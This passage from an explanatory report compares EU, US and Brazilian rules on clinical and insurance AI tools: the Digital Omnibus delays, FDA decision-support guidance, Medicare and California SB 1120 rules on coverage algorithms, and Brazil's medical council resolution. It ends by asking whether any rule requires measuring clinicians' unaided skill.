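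None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026. According to a table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the deadline for Annex III systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and that for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Freshfields points out that the obligations themselves have not changed.

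The rules for devices could still change before 2028. Manufacturers had wanted to meet the AI requirements entirely through medical device law, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that industrial AI received an exemption and medical devices did not. However, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

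If a triage tool is both a medical device and on the Annex III list, its developer follows the assessment procedure in device law. Existing device assessors can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions from 27 July 2026 until January 2028. The duties for devices begin about six months after that, so assessors that want to continue will need a new designation.

Two other changes in the Omnibus affect safeguards in hospitals. The first allows organisations that use high-risk AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, which makes it easier to audit tools by patient group. The second weakens the duty to train staff, because organisations previously had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development.

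### United States rules

The FDA regulates CADe as a medical device and authorised the first such product for colonoscopy, GI Genius, in 2021. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 29 January 2026, confirms that software for detecting abnormalities in medical images remains a device. Some other decision-support software is exempt if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them.

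Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for this exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. By that logic, a sepsis alert that calls for action within hours is a device. The guidance is not legally binding, but it explains how FDA interprets the law.

The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Its 2022 guidance required several options, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Now the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of the FDA's examples, software assigns patients with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgical specialist, and a clinician reviews the recommendation. If clinicians nearly always accepted its recommendations, the software could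 in effect determine who sees the specialist.

Another example is a tool that estimates a patient's risk of death after a lung transplant. The FDA wouldn't enforce device rules if a clinician reviewed the estimate and used it for planning and shared decisions. The example doesn't cover using the same estimate to rank patients for a donor lung. A tool's regulatory treatment can therefore depend on its stated purpose rather than its calculations.

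Cooley criticises FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. That criticism applies to the 6 January version, which FDA replaced later that month. More recent experiments with mammograms would have given the agency stronger evidence.

The FDA generally doesn't regulate insurers' coverage algorithms, because American law excludes administrative software from the definition of a medical device. But since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial based on medical necessity. CMS told insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care after a hospital stay.

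California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, goes further for the health insurers it covers. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers must consider the patient's medical history, open their algorithms to inspection, and periodically review the algorithms' performance. Federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 offers little help to patients in disputes like the one over nH Predict.

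The inspection and review duties address errors that a sign-off can miss. But neither the Medicare rules nor SB 1120 requires insurers to test whether their reviewers would reach the same decision without seeing the algorithm's output.

### Brazil's medical council resolution

In Brazil, a Federal Council of Medicine resolution that took effect in late August sets rules for both doctors and medical institutions (CFM, 2026). Doctors keep final authority over diagnosis and treatment, and may reject the AI's advice or switch the AI off. Institutions must not impose targets or policies that control doctors' decisions. This rule would appear to forbid a target like the one STAT described at UnitedHealth, if it applied to doctors in Brazil.

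Doctors must also record in the patient's notes when they have used AI to support a decision. These records would help an endoscopy department tell aided from unaided examinations, although CFM doesn't require it to compare them. Institutions must check for differences in AI results between patient groups, and withdraw a system if they can't remove a serious bias. Patients and professionals must be able to question AI-based results and have them reviewed.

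The resolution sorts tools by risk. It classes a tool as medium-risk partly on the assumption that the responsible doctor will catch its errors before they cause harm. Deskilling would weaken that assumption, but CFM doesn't ask institutions to test it. The resolution also gives appointment scheduling as an example of a low-risk use, which may understate the risk if a clinic uses predictions of missed appointments to decide whom to double-book.

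Enforcement may face a legal challenge. The Brazilian law firm Machado Meyer questions whether a medical council has the authority to regulate how organisations develop and govern AI.

### Does any rule require unaided skill to be measured?

None of these EU, American or Brazilian rules requires a hospital or insurer to measure how well its staff perform without AI. The EU AI Act comes close by requiring competent overseers. A hospital could test its staff without AI to show that it complies, but the Act doesn't require such tests. ESGE's curriculum is professional advice rather than law.

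If doctors did only 30 unaided colonoscopies a year, a regulator could not usefully set a minimum annual unaided ADR for each doctor, because a doctor with a true rate of 28% could easily record anything between about 12% and 44% by chance. It would be more practical to require departments to report their overall unaided ADR and to test individual doctors with video clips.
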